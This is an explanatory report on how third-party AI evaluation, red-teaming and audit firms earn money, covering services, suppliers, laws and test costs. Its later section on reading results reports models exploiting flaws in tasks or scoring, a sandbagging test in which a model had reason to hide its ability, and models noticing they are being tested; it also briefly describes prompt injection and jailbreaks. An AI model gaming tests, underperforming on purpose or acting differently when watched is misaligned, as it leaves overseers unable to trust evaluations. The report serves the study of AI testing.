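# How third-party AI evaluation and red-teaming firms make money

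## Who tests AI systems for other companies, and what do they sell?

Third-party AI evaluation is the testing of an AI system by an organisation that neither built the system nor runs it. The customers are companies that train AI models, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and a far larger number of banks, hospitals, retailers and software firms that use those models. The suppliers include start-ups that specialise in breaking chatbots, security consultancies, accounting firms, non-profit research groups and government institutes. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only a few hundred full-time staff are dedicated to safety testing of the most advanced models, mostly at non-profits and government institutes.

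The industry has no settled vocabulary for these services. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN says the terms "AI assurance" and "AI audit" are "so semantically charged it's almost impossible to know what we're actually talking about" in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, an essay based on interviews with testers. The distinctions matter commercially because a buyer can pay for one service while expecting another.

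### Five services for one bank

Suppose a bank is about to launch a customer-service agent. An agent is an AI system that uses tools and takes a series of steps by itself. The bank's agent reads a customer's message, looks up the account and can freeze a card.

An evaluation is a structured measurement of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. The bank might write a thousand typical questions, run them through the agent and count the correct answers. The agent may answer the same question differently on a second try, so a careful tester repeats the run and reports a margin of error. Another language model often marks the answers, and people check a sample of its marks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring method, which testers can run on many models. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called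 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, defines an evaluation as a set of tasks presented to a model, but adds that others call this a benchmark and use "evaluation" for the whole exercise. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the testing firm Humane Intelligence, uses the broader meaning. Fathom reports that she includes deciding what to measure, choosing the methods and analysing the results, which is much more work than running a benchmark and presumably costs more.

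Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find failures before others do. A red teamer might pose as a customer and try to talk the bank's agent into revealing a stranger's balance, or hide instructions in a document that the agent will read, a technique known as prompt injection. The bank receives a list of attacks that worked, whereas an evaluation would have given it an average score. What the team finds depends on what it set out to do, and a test badly matched to its goal leaves the owner with false confidence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of testing a bank's physical security, where lockpicks help a team test the doors but look suspicious if the team is trying to talk its way past the staff.

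Red teaming an agent does not replace ordinary security work either. *AI security testing*, guidance from the security standards non-profit OWASP, separates three activities: conventional attacks on the surrounding software, checks that the model still performs as specified, and attacks on the model itself. The bank needs all three, and may have to buy them from different firms.

An audit checks a company's claims, systems and practices against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that others can rely on. If the bank has told its regulator that a person reviews every frozen card within an hour, an auditor would read the logs, interview the staff and report whether that is true. Brundage and colleagues call confirming a specific claim "verification", and their audits combine it with evaluation. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) use "audit" more narrowly in *Toward Third-Party Assurance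 of AI Systems*. Borrowing from business accounting, they use it for an examination of outcomes, mostly after launch. They reserve "assurance" for work that also examines how the company built the system and continues throughout the system's life. Under their definition, the interviews about the bank's procedures would fall outside the audit. Because definitions differ, a contract for an "AI audit" needs to state in writing what the audit covers.

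Certification confirms that a company or product meets a published standard. The bank could seek it under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) compared ten governance instruments, including this standard, and found that none required evidence that an AI system benefits the people it serves. The paper comes from the Digital Trust Council and argues for a new kind of certificate, so the Council has an interest in finding fault with existing ones. Still, ISO/IEC 42001 is designed to cover management, so a certificate would show that the bank has a procedure for testing its agent, but a customer could not infer from it that the agent keeps balances secret.

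Runtime protection is software that blocks bad inputs or outputs while the system is in use. It would inspect each message between the bank's customers and the agent. Blue41, a security firm, distinguishes guardrails, which catch known patterns of attack, from monitoring, which looks for odd behaviour such as an agent opening a database for the first time. Unlike the other four services, runtime protection changes what happens to the customer's message. Some firms sell it alongside tests. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists two products from the security firm Gray Swan, Shade for continuous testing and Cygnal for runtime protection.

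### Developers and deployers

A developer is a company that trains an AI model. A deployer uses an AI system in its own products or operations, whoever built the model. One company can be both, as OpenAI is when it runs ChatGPT on its own models, but a tester has different questions to answer for each role.

AI developers test new models to learn what they can do, especially whether they can do anything dangerous, and they do most of this work themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and risks, and found that 68% were internal. Outsiders supply expertise the developer lacks and check its methods. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large developers, says external evaluators can help confirm that internal tests effectively measure the relevant capabilities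 and risks. At a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), OpenAI's Lama Ahmad described a wider mix of outside work: a network of red teamers who look for new kinds of risk, specialist assessments by bodies such as government institutes, and support for independent research on better tests.

When developers share non-public information with outside testers, the testing focuses on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks and on deception by the model, according to Brundage and colleagues. Most testers get black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs but cannot inspect its internal workings. They rarely have more than a few weeks to test a model before its release, and often have only days.

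A deployer wants to know whether its own configuration is safe to use. A configuration is the model together with the instructions, data, tools and permissions around it. Standard Chartered, an international bank, built a tool that drafts emails for the staff who look after wealthy clients. According to PwC UK, the accounting firm PwC was the tool's independent tester. AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) lists the parts: the language model, a gateway that controls the flow of data, a layer that brings in client information and risk profiles, and the screen the staff use. A fault in the data layer could put one client's details into another's email even if the model worked correctly, and testing the model alone would not reveal it.

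The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit arm of Singapore's technology regulator, ran a pilot that paired 17 deployers of AI applications with 16 testing firms. Every application was live or due to go live. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that most deployers worried about accuracy and robustness, rules specific to their use, and harmful content. Testers rarely used off-the-shelf benchmarks, except to check for harmful content in applications open to the public. They mostly wrote test data for the particular use, and many added red teaming or simulations of unusual situations. The sample is small and the participants were volunteers with an interest in testing, but the reason for tailoring tests applies more widely. The foundation points out that a hospital can tolerate far fewer invented answers than an internal helpdesk, even if both run on the same model.

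A firm that has written a hard test of hacking skill for one developer can reuse it on the next model, or on a rival's, until models master the test or its answers leak into their training data. Work for deployers is harder to reuse. Chowdhury told Fathom that she helps the client define what "good" means "a hundred percent of the time". She gave the example of a carmaker worried about distracted drivers, for whom her firm had to devise a test from scratch. Deployers outnumber developers as customers, and each one brings more custom work.

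### What the trade took from penetration testing and auditing

Penetration testers break into a company's computers with its permission. They agree rules of engagement with the company, chain small weaknesses together towards a goal such as stealing data, and write a report that ranks the flaws by severity and recommends repairs. AI red teaming has kept this format almost unchanged. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet*, describes a service that begins with a threat model and rules of engagement. The attacks follow, and the customer then receives an executive summary, transcripts it can reproduce, severity ratings and a prioritised list of fixes. Software companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for each flaw they report. Gray Swan's contest platform works in much the same way, letting people earn money by attacking AI models.

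Red-teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack proves little about its security, because a more patient or better-funded attacker might still get through.

Practitioners disagree about how far the comparison holds. At the workshop that Stanford HAI covered, Casey Ellis, who founded the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, said that discovering flaws in AI is very similar to discovering them in software. Chowdhury thought AI was harder, since its behaviour is probabilistic and the mechanism behind a failure is difficult to pin down. They could both be right if Ellis's view applies to finding flaws and Chowdhury's to repairing them. Nicholas Carlini, a Google DeepMind researcher and former penetration tester, raised a more practical problem. Penetration testers have rules about whom to tell of a flaw and when. AI had no such rules for deciding whom to tell first, though a flaw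 in a developer's model may affect every deployer that uses it.

Third-party AI testing took from financial auditing the idea that an outsider can read confidential records and publish a conclusion that others accept without seeing those records. Brundage and colleagues compare a system card to a financial statement, and a developer's safety and security measures to a company's internal controls. Like accountants, they also state how much confidence a conclusion deserves, using a four-level scale for AI audits. They think current practice reaches the lowest level, and they count a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by the non-profit METR among the first examples. AI testing also shares with accounting the "auditee pays" arrangement, in which the company under test chooses and pays the tester.

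AI testers lack the institutions that make audit opinions comparable across companies. American accountants check the books against common accounting principles, and a public oversight board inspects the auditors of listed companies. AI testers usually agree on the criteria with each client. A developer can also change a model the week after the tester reports, whereas the accounts for a past year stay the same.

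### The kinds of supplier

Companies pay specialist security testers, such as Gray Swan and Haize Labs, to attack their AI systems. Gray Swan markets its private red teaming to companies launching their first AI product and to model builders that have already run automated tests. It picks its testers from the best performers among more than 15,000 people on its contest platform, and sells the work as an engagement, a project with an agreed scope and an end.

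Benchmark companies such as Artificial Analysis run the same tests on many models and publish the scores. They earn money from private tests and subscriptions to fuller data. Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by visitors' votes rather than against an answer key. Visitors type a request, compare replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Arena charges developers and other businesses for evaluations that use the same pool of visitors.

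With testing software, a customer's own engineers can run the attacks, including on every new version of a product. Agent Security Index compared sixteen such tools in November 2026, ten of them open source. Promptfoo, now part of OpenAI, measures usage in probes (single test inputs) and provides a free monthly allowance. Enkrypt AI sells monthly plans.

General security consultancies have added AI work to their existing services. Trail of Bits examines the software libraries, data and hardware around a model, trains clients' staff, and compares models' hacking skill with that of experts and novices. Accounting firms such as PwC compete for similar projects. Certification bodies include A-LIGN and SGS, a large inspection company. Papakonstantinou and colleagues list SGS as a partner in the Digital Trust Label, a Swiss mark aimed at consumers.

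Non-profits such as METR, which studies how well models do tasks without human help, and SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, rely on donations for much of this kind of work. Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which test developers' models before release.

Buyers find the commercial suppliers hard to tell apart. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, many cannot judge whether a vendor is able to test a system's real behaviour or only runs a packaged set of jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its rules. OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* lists warning signs for such buyers, and Singapore's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) continues the work of the pilot by introducing deployers to testers. Most suppliers do have a main product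 and a usual way of charging for it:

| Kind of supplier | What it sells | Main customers | Charging unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist security tester | Red teaming by experts | Developers and deployers | Engagement |
| Benchmark company | Model scores, data and private tests | Developers and companies choosing a model | Subscription or commissioned test |
| Crowd-based ranking | Evaluations from users' votes | Mainly developers | Evaluation contract |
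| Testing software | Automated attacks and evaluations | Mainly deployers | Probes used or monthly plan |
| General security consultancy or accounting firm | Security assessment, application testing, training | Developers and deployers | Project, often priced by staff time |
| Certification body | Audit against a standard, and a certificate | Developers and deployers | Initial audit plus repeat audits |
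| Non-profit | Tests for dangerous capabilities and behaviour | Developers | Often no fee; sometimes a contract |
| Government institute | Pre-deployment assessment | Developers | No fee |

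## Why do companies pay for an outside test?

Companies pay for an outside test when their own staff lack a skill, or when someone else, such as a customer or a regulator, won't trust the company's own results. Otherwise they can test their AI systems themselves, and developers already run about two-thirds of the evaluations they cite in their system cards. A client that only wants to find faults can stop paying once it hires the right engineer or buys the right software, but one that has to convince somebody else must keep hiring outsiders because its own staff aren't independent.

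### Finding faults before they become expensive

Chowdhury told Fathom that companies increasingly "stack" evaluations, running several kinds of test on the same product. The bank in the earlier example might use a benchmark for routine questions, human red teamers for fraud, and a language model to grade long conversations. Chowdhury also matches large companies with suitable tools, because the employee who needs them often has a different main job.

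A client with a good internal testing team may get more from an outside test, even though it needs one less. Shea Brown, who runs the audit firm BABL AI, told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can meet so many different situations. If the client has not built a way to run repeatable tests, Brown said, an outside auditor can at best attack the agent or test small components one at a time.

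Companies pay for outside tests more from fear of failure than from curiosity about quality. If the bank's agent reveals customers' balances, the bank faces compensation claims, lawyers' fees and lost business, and a test that prevents this costs little by comparison. But a test also leaves a written record. If the tester reports a fault and the bank launches anyway, a customer's lawyer may later use the report against it. Some companies will therefore want to keep their test results private. The law firm DLA Piper advises employers in New York City to consider having outside lawyers run a "privileged" review of their audits, meaning one that they may be able to keep out of court. The firm presumably has a commercial interest in this advice, since employers could hire it to run the review.

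### What the law requires in late 2026

Four laws are often cited as reasons to hire an AI tester, but only one of them flatly requires it.

| Law | Whom it covers | Outside tester | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with its code of practice for general-purpose models | Developers of the most capable models | Required by the voluntary code, with two exceptions | Enforcement began in August 2026 |
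| California's SB 53 | Large developers of advanced models | Disclosure only | In force |
| New York State's RAISE Act | Large developers of advanced models | Disclosure only | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | Employers that use automated hiring tools | Required every year | In force since July 2023 |

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The code of practice sets out one way to meet those duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign the code agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate each such model, in addition to their own tests.

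A signatory can skip outside evaluation if its new model is about as safe as one that has already passed a full assessment. To show this, it must foresee no materially different risk, find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, and know of no other difference that would add to the risk. It can also skip outside evaluation if it searches early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still fails to appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. Although a shortage of suppliers raises their fees in most markets, a shortage of evaluators could excuse signatories from paying for a test.

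Where the code applies, it calls for more than most outside testers now get. Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information and computing power. The code also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while testers now often have only a few days.

However, the code is voluntary. Developers may show that they comply with the Act by other means, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The code also applies to very few customers. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would fall under the systemic-risk duties. Suppose, for illustration, that 15 developers each release four covered models a year and hire a separate evaluator for each of the code's four named risks: biological, chemical and similar weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. That makes 240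 evaluations a year worldwide, or fewer if any models qualify as similarly safe. The chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years, but they wanted the European Commission to narrow the rules so that the duties would not cover more companies.

Companies that deploy AI for high-risk uses, such as hiring, do not yet have to follow the EU AI Act's rules for those uses. The rules were due to apply by now, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. Any work these rules create for outside assessors is at least a year away.

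As introduced, New York's RAISE Act would have required large developers to retain third-party auditors, and a policy group in California recommended such audits too. Neither state's final law includes that requirement, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Both instead require disclosure. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also publish the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer could presumably comply by reporting that none did. California requires identical frameworks and transparency reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE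 Act to Align More Closely with California*.

A developer that discloses its testing plans can still become legally bound by them. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own framework, and up to $3 million for each later violation. A large developer whose framework promises an outside test before every release therefore risks a penalty if it skips one, so a cautious developer has a reason to promise less.

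The RAISE Act does not cover companies that only use other developers' models or build applications on them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026), so it creates no direct demand for outside tests from deployers. For example, it does not require a bank that builds a customer-service agent on another developer's model to test anything.

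### Did New York City's mandate create a market?

New York City is the clearest test of what happens when a law requires an outside auditor. Under Local Law 144, an employer that uses certain automated tools to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the results and notify applicants. The auditor calculates how often the tool favours candidates of each sex and racial group. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's "impact ratio" is 40% divided by 50%, or 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

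Few employers published audit reports or notices to applicants. For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023, a few months after the law took effect. They spent up to half an hour on each, as a determined job seeker might. The researchers confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5%) had posted audit reports and 12 (about 4%) had posted notices. The sample leaned towards professional jobs because it drew mainly on companies that had hired Cornell graduates.

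*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a longer search, which covered every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. It found only 44 reports, posted by 31 organisations and produced by 11 auditors. The reports covered about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, although an industry survey had found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. The law does not cover all such software, so the two percentages do not show how many companies comply.

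Those 44 reports average four per auditor over sixteen months, but three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and Brown's BABL AI, produced 56% of them. The other eight averaged around two each. The law requires a new audit every year, but Gerchick and colleagues could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of 25 reports from 2023. The employers that did publish again almost always kept the same auditor.

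Published reports undercount the audits that firms sold. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit of a system covered by the law and then declined to post it. One plausible reason, according to *Null Compliance*, is that a poor result could help a federal regulator or a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case. The fine for not posting an audit could in theory reach $547,500 a year, but a lawsuit could cost much more. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios in the study fell below 0.8, which fits this explanation. The results could also mean that most of the tools were fair, but auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market fail the 0.8 test.

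The law also leaves employers to decide whether it applies to them. It covers a tool only if the employer relies on it heavily, for example by letting its output outweigh every other factor or overrule a human judgement, so two employers with the same software can reach opposite conclusions. Of 26 employers that replied to a survey for *Null Compliance*, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. Outsiders cannot check this, so they cannot tell whether an employer is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers.

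One analysis can also serve several employers, because the law lets an auditor pool data from companies that use the same vendor's tool. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in reports posted by different employers, mostly for tools from the hiring-software company HireVue. A rule may therefore create much less work for auditors than the number of employers it covers would suggest.

Employers had little reason to fear being caught. The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law up to June 2025 and judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the responsible department. City staff had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff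 found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which could bring auditors more customers.

Some companies buy an audit without conceding that the law requires one. In *Independent bias audit* (2026), the accounting firm PwC reserves the right to argue that its hiring tool falls outside the law, but still reports an outside audit of 95,715 application records. The audit was completed in May 2026, before PwC began using the tool. For a large employer with a reputation to protect, an audit may cost less than a dispute with the city.

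The New York evidence suggests that a legal duty creates paying customers, and that their number depends on how the duty is worded and enforced. The EU code avoids some of the city's difficulties because the Commission can identify five to fifteen developers and ask each for its results, but so few buyers cannot make a large market.

### Customers who ask for proof

A supplier may buy a test because its customers demand one. For example, a bank might refuse to sign with a chatbot company until it sees an independent report on data leaks. The chatbot company then pays for a report that it can also show to other banks. This demand is attractive to testers because the supplier can compare the fee with the value of the contracts it hopes to win.

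New York's Local Law 144 makes employers, not software vendors, responsible for having hiring tools audited. Yet a month after it took effect, five of the 19 audit reports that researchers had found came from vendors, who were probably trying to reassure employers. Some vendors also used audits as advertising. Gerchick and colleagues cite one that wrote that its audit had ensured no biases influenced its screening features, a conclusion that no audit of this type could support.

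Except in hiring, evidence of demand is easier to find in interviews than in contracts. The deployers who spoke to Fathom wanted independent assurance they could point to. Because buyers struggle to tell testers apart, a Fortune 100 company looking for an evaluator tends to call one of a handful of recognised firms. That helps those firms, but a purchasing department cannot easily write a requirement to hire a reputable tester into a standard contract. Certificates are easier to require, which is one reason testing firms sell them.

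Governments could create demand in the same way, as large customers. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues recommended that public bodies require audits of advanced AI in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for health and defence. The recommendation was meant to speed up adoption, which suggests that such rules were not yet common.

### Insurers and investors

An insurer has a financial interest in knowing how often an AI system fails. It could refuse to cover the bank's agent until an outside firm tests it, exclude any kind of failure the tester did not examine, or charge less after a good result.

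A bank can afford to pay more for a test when its insurer trusts the tester, because its premium then falls further. For example, suppose the insurer expects a 3% chance each year that the bank's AI agent will cause a leak costing £2 million. The expected claim is £60,000, and the insurer adds 50% for expenses, uncertainty and profit, making the premium £90,000. The bank then pays for a test and repairs the faults. If the insurer now believes the chance is 1%, the premium falls to £30,000 and the bank saves £60,000 a year. If the insurer only partly trusts the tester and lowers its estimate to 2.5%, the premium falls to £75,000 and the bank saves £15,000 a year.

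Insurers have difficulty turning a test result into the probability of a claim. A car insurer can compare millions of drivers with their past claims, but AI insurers have far fewer claims to learn from. A red team's success rate is a poor substitute, because an expert who spends a week looking for a fault behaves differently from a customer who finds one by accident. The system may also change during the policy. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's findings lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold. An insurer that accepted this would have to require a new test after major changes, or charge for the risk of not having one.

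Public evidence of cover sold on these terms is scarce, and the business seems immature. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still urging governments to decide on insurers' requests to exclude AI risks from their policies. A company can't know whether it needs separate AI cover until it knows whether its ordinary policy covers an AI failure. Testers also have trouble with insurance. Brown told Fathom that auditors need specialist cover instead of general liability policies. Nobody has settled who pays when a system passes an independent test and then causes harm. An insurer relying on a test would want to know whether it could recover its losses from the tester.

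Investors have a similar interest. A fund about to invest in an AI company could commission a test as part of its checks, and Brundage and colleagues argue that audits would let investors commit money with more confidence. But this work would be occasional, because funds check companies when they are about to invest, and a fund that expects to profit from rapid growth may not want to delay a deal for safety tests. Accounting offers a mixed precedent. Fathom notes that investors had no standardised way to verify companies' financial claims before the American securities laws of 1933 and 1934. Although investors had good reason to want one, it took legislation to provide it.

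### How large is the demand without mandates?

Brundage and colleagues make the fullest case that testing can grow without a general legal requirement. Users, investors and insurers all need to know whether a developer's safeguards work. The developer can't publish all the details, since some would help attackers or competitors, and outsiders have good reason to doubt a company's assessment of itself. An auditor with confidential access avoids both problems. Companies already share sensitive information with financial auditors, possible acquirers and penetration testers, so secrecy need not prevent AI audits. Several contributors to the paper work for testing organisations or for the AI Underwriting Company, an insurance start-up, and would gain if testing grew as the paper forecasts.

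The argument explains why many people would benefit from audits, but it is less convincing about who will pay for them. An insurer or a customer benefits from a published conclusion even if it paid nothing, so each can wait for someone else to commission the work. Brundage and colleagues accept that present incentives are too weak, and list strengthening them among the most urgent tasks. Brown, whose firm would profit from more demand, expects legal and other risks to create it "pretty soon". For now, companies probably buy tests more often because they want to find faults or fear a public failure than because of insurers or investors.

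Official estimates of the market's size cover much more than independent testing. In 2024 the UK government estimated that 524 firms in Britain supplied AI assurance goods and services, employing more than 12,000 people and generating about £1 billion. Only 84 specialised in AI assurance, while the rest also had other business. The goods and services include software and advice that a company can buy without letting an outsider test its system.

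## How does a firm earn money from a single test?

A testing firm makes a profit on a single test if the client's fee exceeds what the firm spends on staff, computing and security. If the fee is fixed, the firm quotes it before knowing how hard the work will be or when the client will hand over the model, so underestimating its costs reduces its profit.

In an invented example, a developer wants to know, before release, whether its new model could break into company networks. A testing firm charges $450,000 and assigns four testers for ten weeks. Each tester costs the firm $9,000 a week, which covers pay and a share of the office, security and management. Together the testers cost $360,000, and running the model costs another $40,000. If everything goes to plan, the firm keeps $50,000, or 11% of the fee.

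### Agreeing on the question

The developer and the tester must first agree on what the test should establish. The Frontier Model Forum describes several jobs that outside assessors do, and these jobs differ considerably in cost. An assessor can check the developer's own work by rerunning its tests, reviewing their design, or judging whether the results support its conclusions. A design review takes expert time but little computing. A rerun needs a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure, including the exact prompts, and these are often hard to get. An assessor can also apply its own methods, which takes longest when it has to invent them. Or the developer can hire outsiders to fill a gap in its own team, such as a biosecurity specialist to help design a test.

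OpenAI chose a design review for gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. It had retrained the model to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with it. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), few organisations outside the major developers have the equipment and skill for such an experiment, so OpenAI asked outsiders to criticise the method instead of repeating it. The review took several weeks. OpenAI changed its procedure on the reviewers' advice and published its reasons for rejecting some recommendations. For two other products, ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, it asked biology experts to try out their own scenarios and score how much the model would help a novice. That work mostly needs the experts' time and doesn't require building a simulated network.

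The developer in the invented example wants to know the most its model could do in the hands of a capable hacker. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates this question from how the model compares with its rivals and how well its safeguards resist attack. A fair comparison can give every model the same tools, but a test of maximum skill should give the model the best tools a capable user would have. A tester that signs a contract without settling which question the client wants answered may build the wrong test and have to rebuild it at its own expense.

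### Waiting for the model

Assessors must show that they can protect a confidential model before they receive it, according to the Frontier Model Forum. A new firm must therefore pay for access controls and secure computers before it earns its first fee. Brundage and colleagues describe other ways to protect secrets, such as giving testers monitored devices or having them work at the developer's offices. They also want test environments that the developer can't observe, because a developer that sees the questions can train its next model to answer them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software designed to protect both sides, but as of January 2026 only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

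The tester may also need a version of the model with fewer safeguards. If a model refuses to hack anything, the tester learns that its safeguards work but not how well it could hack if someone got round them. OpenAI says it has given testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, access to the model's written reasoning.

Testers get these versions for only a short time. In a Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI said the longest continuous access it gave an outside tester before releasing its o3 model in 2025 was "more than two weeks", choosing that option over "more than three". It capped testers' queries, but at a higher limit than ordinary customers had. Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, reported more than three weeks and no cap, while xAI had commissioned no outside test of its model. If the developer in the invented example is as strict as OpenAI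 was, the testers will have the model for two or three of their ten weeks. They must finish building the test before the model arrives, and can't easily make up lost time if something breaks.

If the developer delivers the model two weeks late and pays nothing extra, the testers still cost the firm $36,000 a week. The delay therefore adds $72,000 in costs and turns the expected profit into a loss.

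| Invented example | On time | Two weeks late | Two weeks late, two testers reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee | $450,000 | $450,000 | $450,000 |
| Testers | $360,000 | $432,000 | $396,000 |
| Model usage | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Left for the firm | $50,000 | –$22,000 | $14,000 |

The profit disappears after about seven working days. A firm with many clients can protect itself by moving idle testers to other paid work, as in the last column, but a small firm may have no other work for them. *Third-Party Evals* (Soroush Pour, 2024) describes the first year of Harmony Intelligence, which Pour co-founded to test for catastrophic risks. The company had four research engineers, so an engagement like this one would have occupied all of them.

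A testing firm could instead charge by the week or add a fee for waiting. The developer has reason to resist, because it would then pay for its own delays. It may prefer to keep its release date and accept a shorter test, which protects the testing firm's margin but gives the firm less evidence for its conclusions.

### Building the test

Much of the work is ordinary software engineering. Pour's two examples are starting large numbers of virtual machines (simulated computers) and restoring them to their original state for every run. In the invented example, the testers build a fictional company's network and ask the model to break in. If the model changes a password on its first attempt and nobody resets the network, the second attempt will be easier or harder than the first, so the testers can't compare the two.

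The testers also have to show that the test measures what the client cares about. A model that answers questions about hacking correctly may still be unable to hack. Pour's firm looked for tests whose results would change people's beliefs about a risk, and used trials with people for comparison. A model's success at breaking into the fictional network means more if experienced hackers need three days to do it than if a student can do it in an hour. But the firm has to find and pay those hackers, and the invented budget doesn't cover this.

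Few people can design such tests. The Frontier Model Forum says few experts combine deep knowledge of a field such as biosecurity with skill in drawing out what a model can do. Developers want to hire the same people, so testing firms presumably have to compete on pay.

Even good designers write some tasks that don't work. OpenAI lists common faults, including missing files, unreliable tools and scoring rules that penalise correct answers. Somebody has to try out each task and fix any faults before testing the model, or a broken task will look like a failure by the model. OpenAI also advises testers to prefer private or newly written tasks, because a model may have seen public ones in training. This makes the results more trustworthy, but a firm that could have used a free public test has to write its own.

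Pour advises learning what clients can accept and delivering that, rather than holding out for a "gold plated" version and delivering nothing. This approach suits a firm with four engineers, though a client may get a test that answers only part of its question.

### Running it

The testers then connect the model to a harness, the software that gives it tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry after a mistake. The harness can change the result. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better on long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier steps so that the model kept the important details. A firm that uses a cheap, simple harness may therefore report that a model can't do something that a determined user could get it to do.

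The firm also has to decide how long to let the model keep trying. Language models process text in tokens, which are pieces of words, and developers charge by the token. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the token limit on a simulated network attack from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59%, according to OpenAI, and was still improving at the upper limit.

That finding is a problem for a firm with a fixed fee. Suppose the $40,000 of model usage in the invented example pays for 100 tasks and ten attempts at each, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt, at $4 per million tokens. Raising the limit to 100 million tokens would cost $400,000, almost the entire fee. The tester can keep the lower limit and state in the report that the model might do better with more, as OpenAI recommends. It can also ask the developer to pay. OpenAI says it offers all its outside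 assessors compensation, as direct payment, subsidised use of its models, or both, and that some decline it. It also says that payment never depends on the results. For a test that uses a lot of computing, free usage could be worth more to the tester than a modest increase in the fee.

The client may also ask for extra runs. Since May 2026, OpenAI has asked those who test its models' capabilities to include at least a baseline run through Codex, its coding agent. This guards against a poor harness, but the tester has to set up and analyse another series of runs.

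### Reading the results

A computer can count how often a model breaks into a network, but people still have to check how it does so. METR estimates the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. OpenAI reports that METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when human reviewers discounted successes in which the model had exploited a flaw in the task or its scoring.

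Models can also perform below their ability. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo Research, a testing organisation, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to hide its ability, since a high score might block its release. The model still answered correctly, but Apollo found clear signs in 52% of the samples that the model suspected a test of its behaviour, which makes the good result harder to interpret. To notice this, the testers had to read the model's reasoning as well as its answers.

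If a tester in the invented example spent 20 minutes reading each of the 1,000 attempts, the work would take more than eight weeks and cost about $75,000. Most firms will read a sample, or have another language model pick out the suspicious cases. Either method saves money but may miss an unusual form of cheating.

### Corrections, the report and the retest

The developer is usually the first to see a draft. Brundage and colleagues think an audited company should have a structured chance to correct factual errors, but not to influence the conclusions. The difference isn't always obvious. A developer might object that the testers used an outdated version of a safeguard, which is a factual point, but checking it could mean rerunning part of the test. The contract should set how many rounds of comments the fee covers, since each round keeps testers from other work.

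OpenAI recommends that the final report state the claim under test, the tasks, the exact system, the harness, the budget and the checks for misleading results. Testers who kept good records can write much of this cheaply, but reconstructing it afterwards is expensive.

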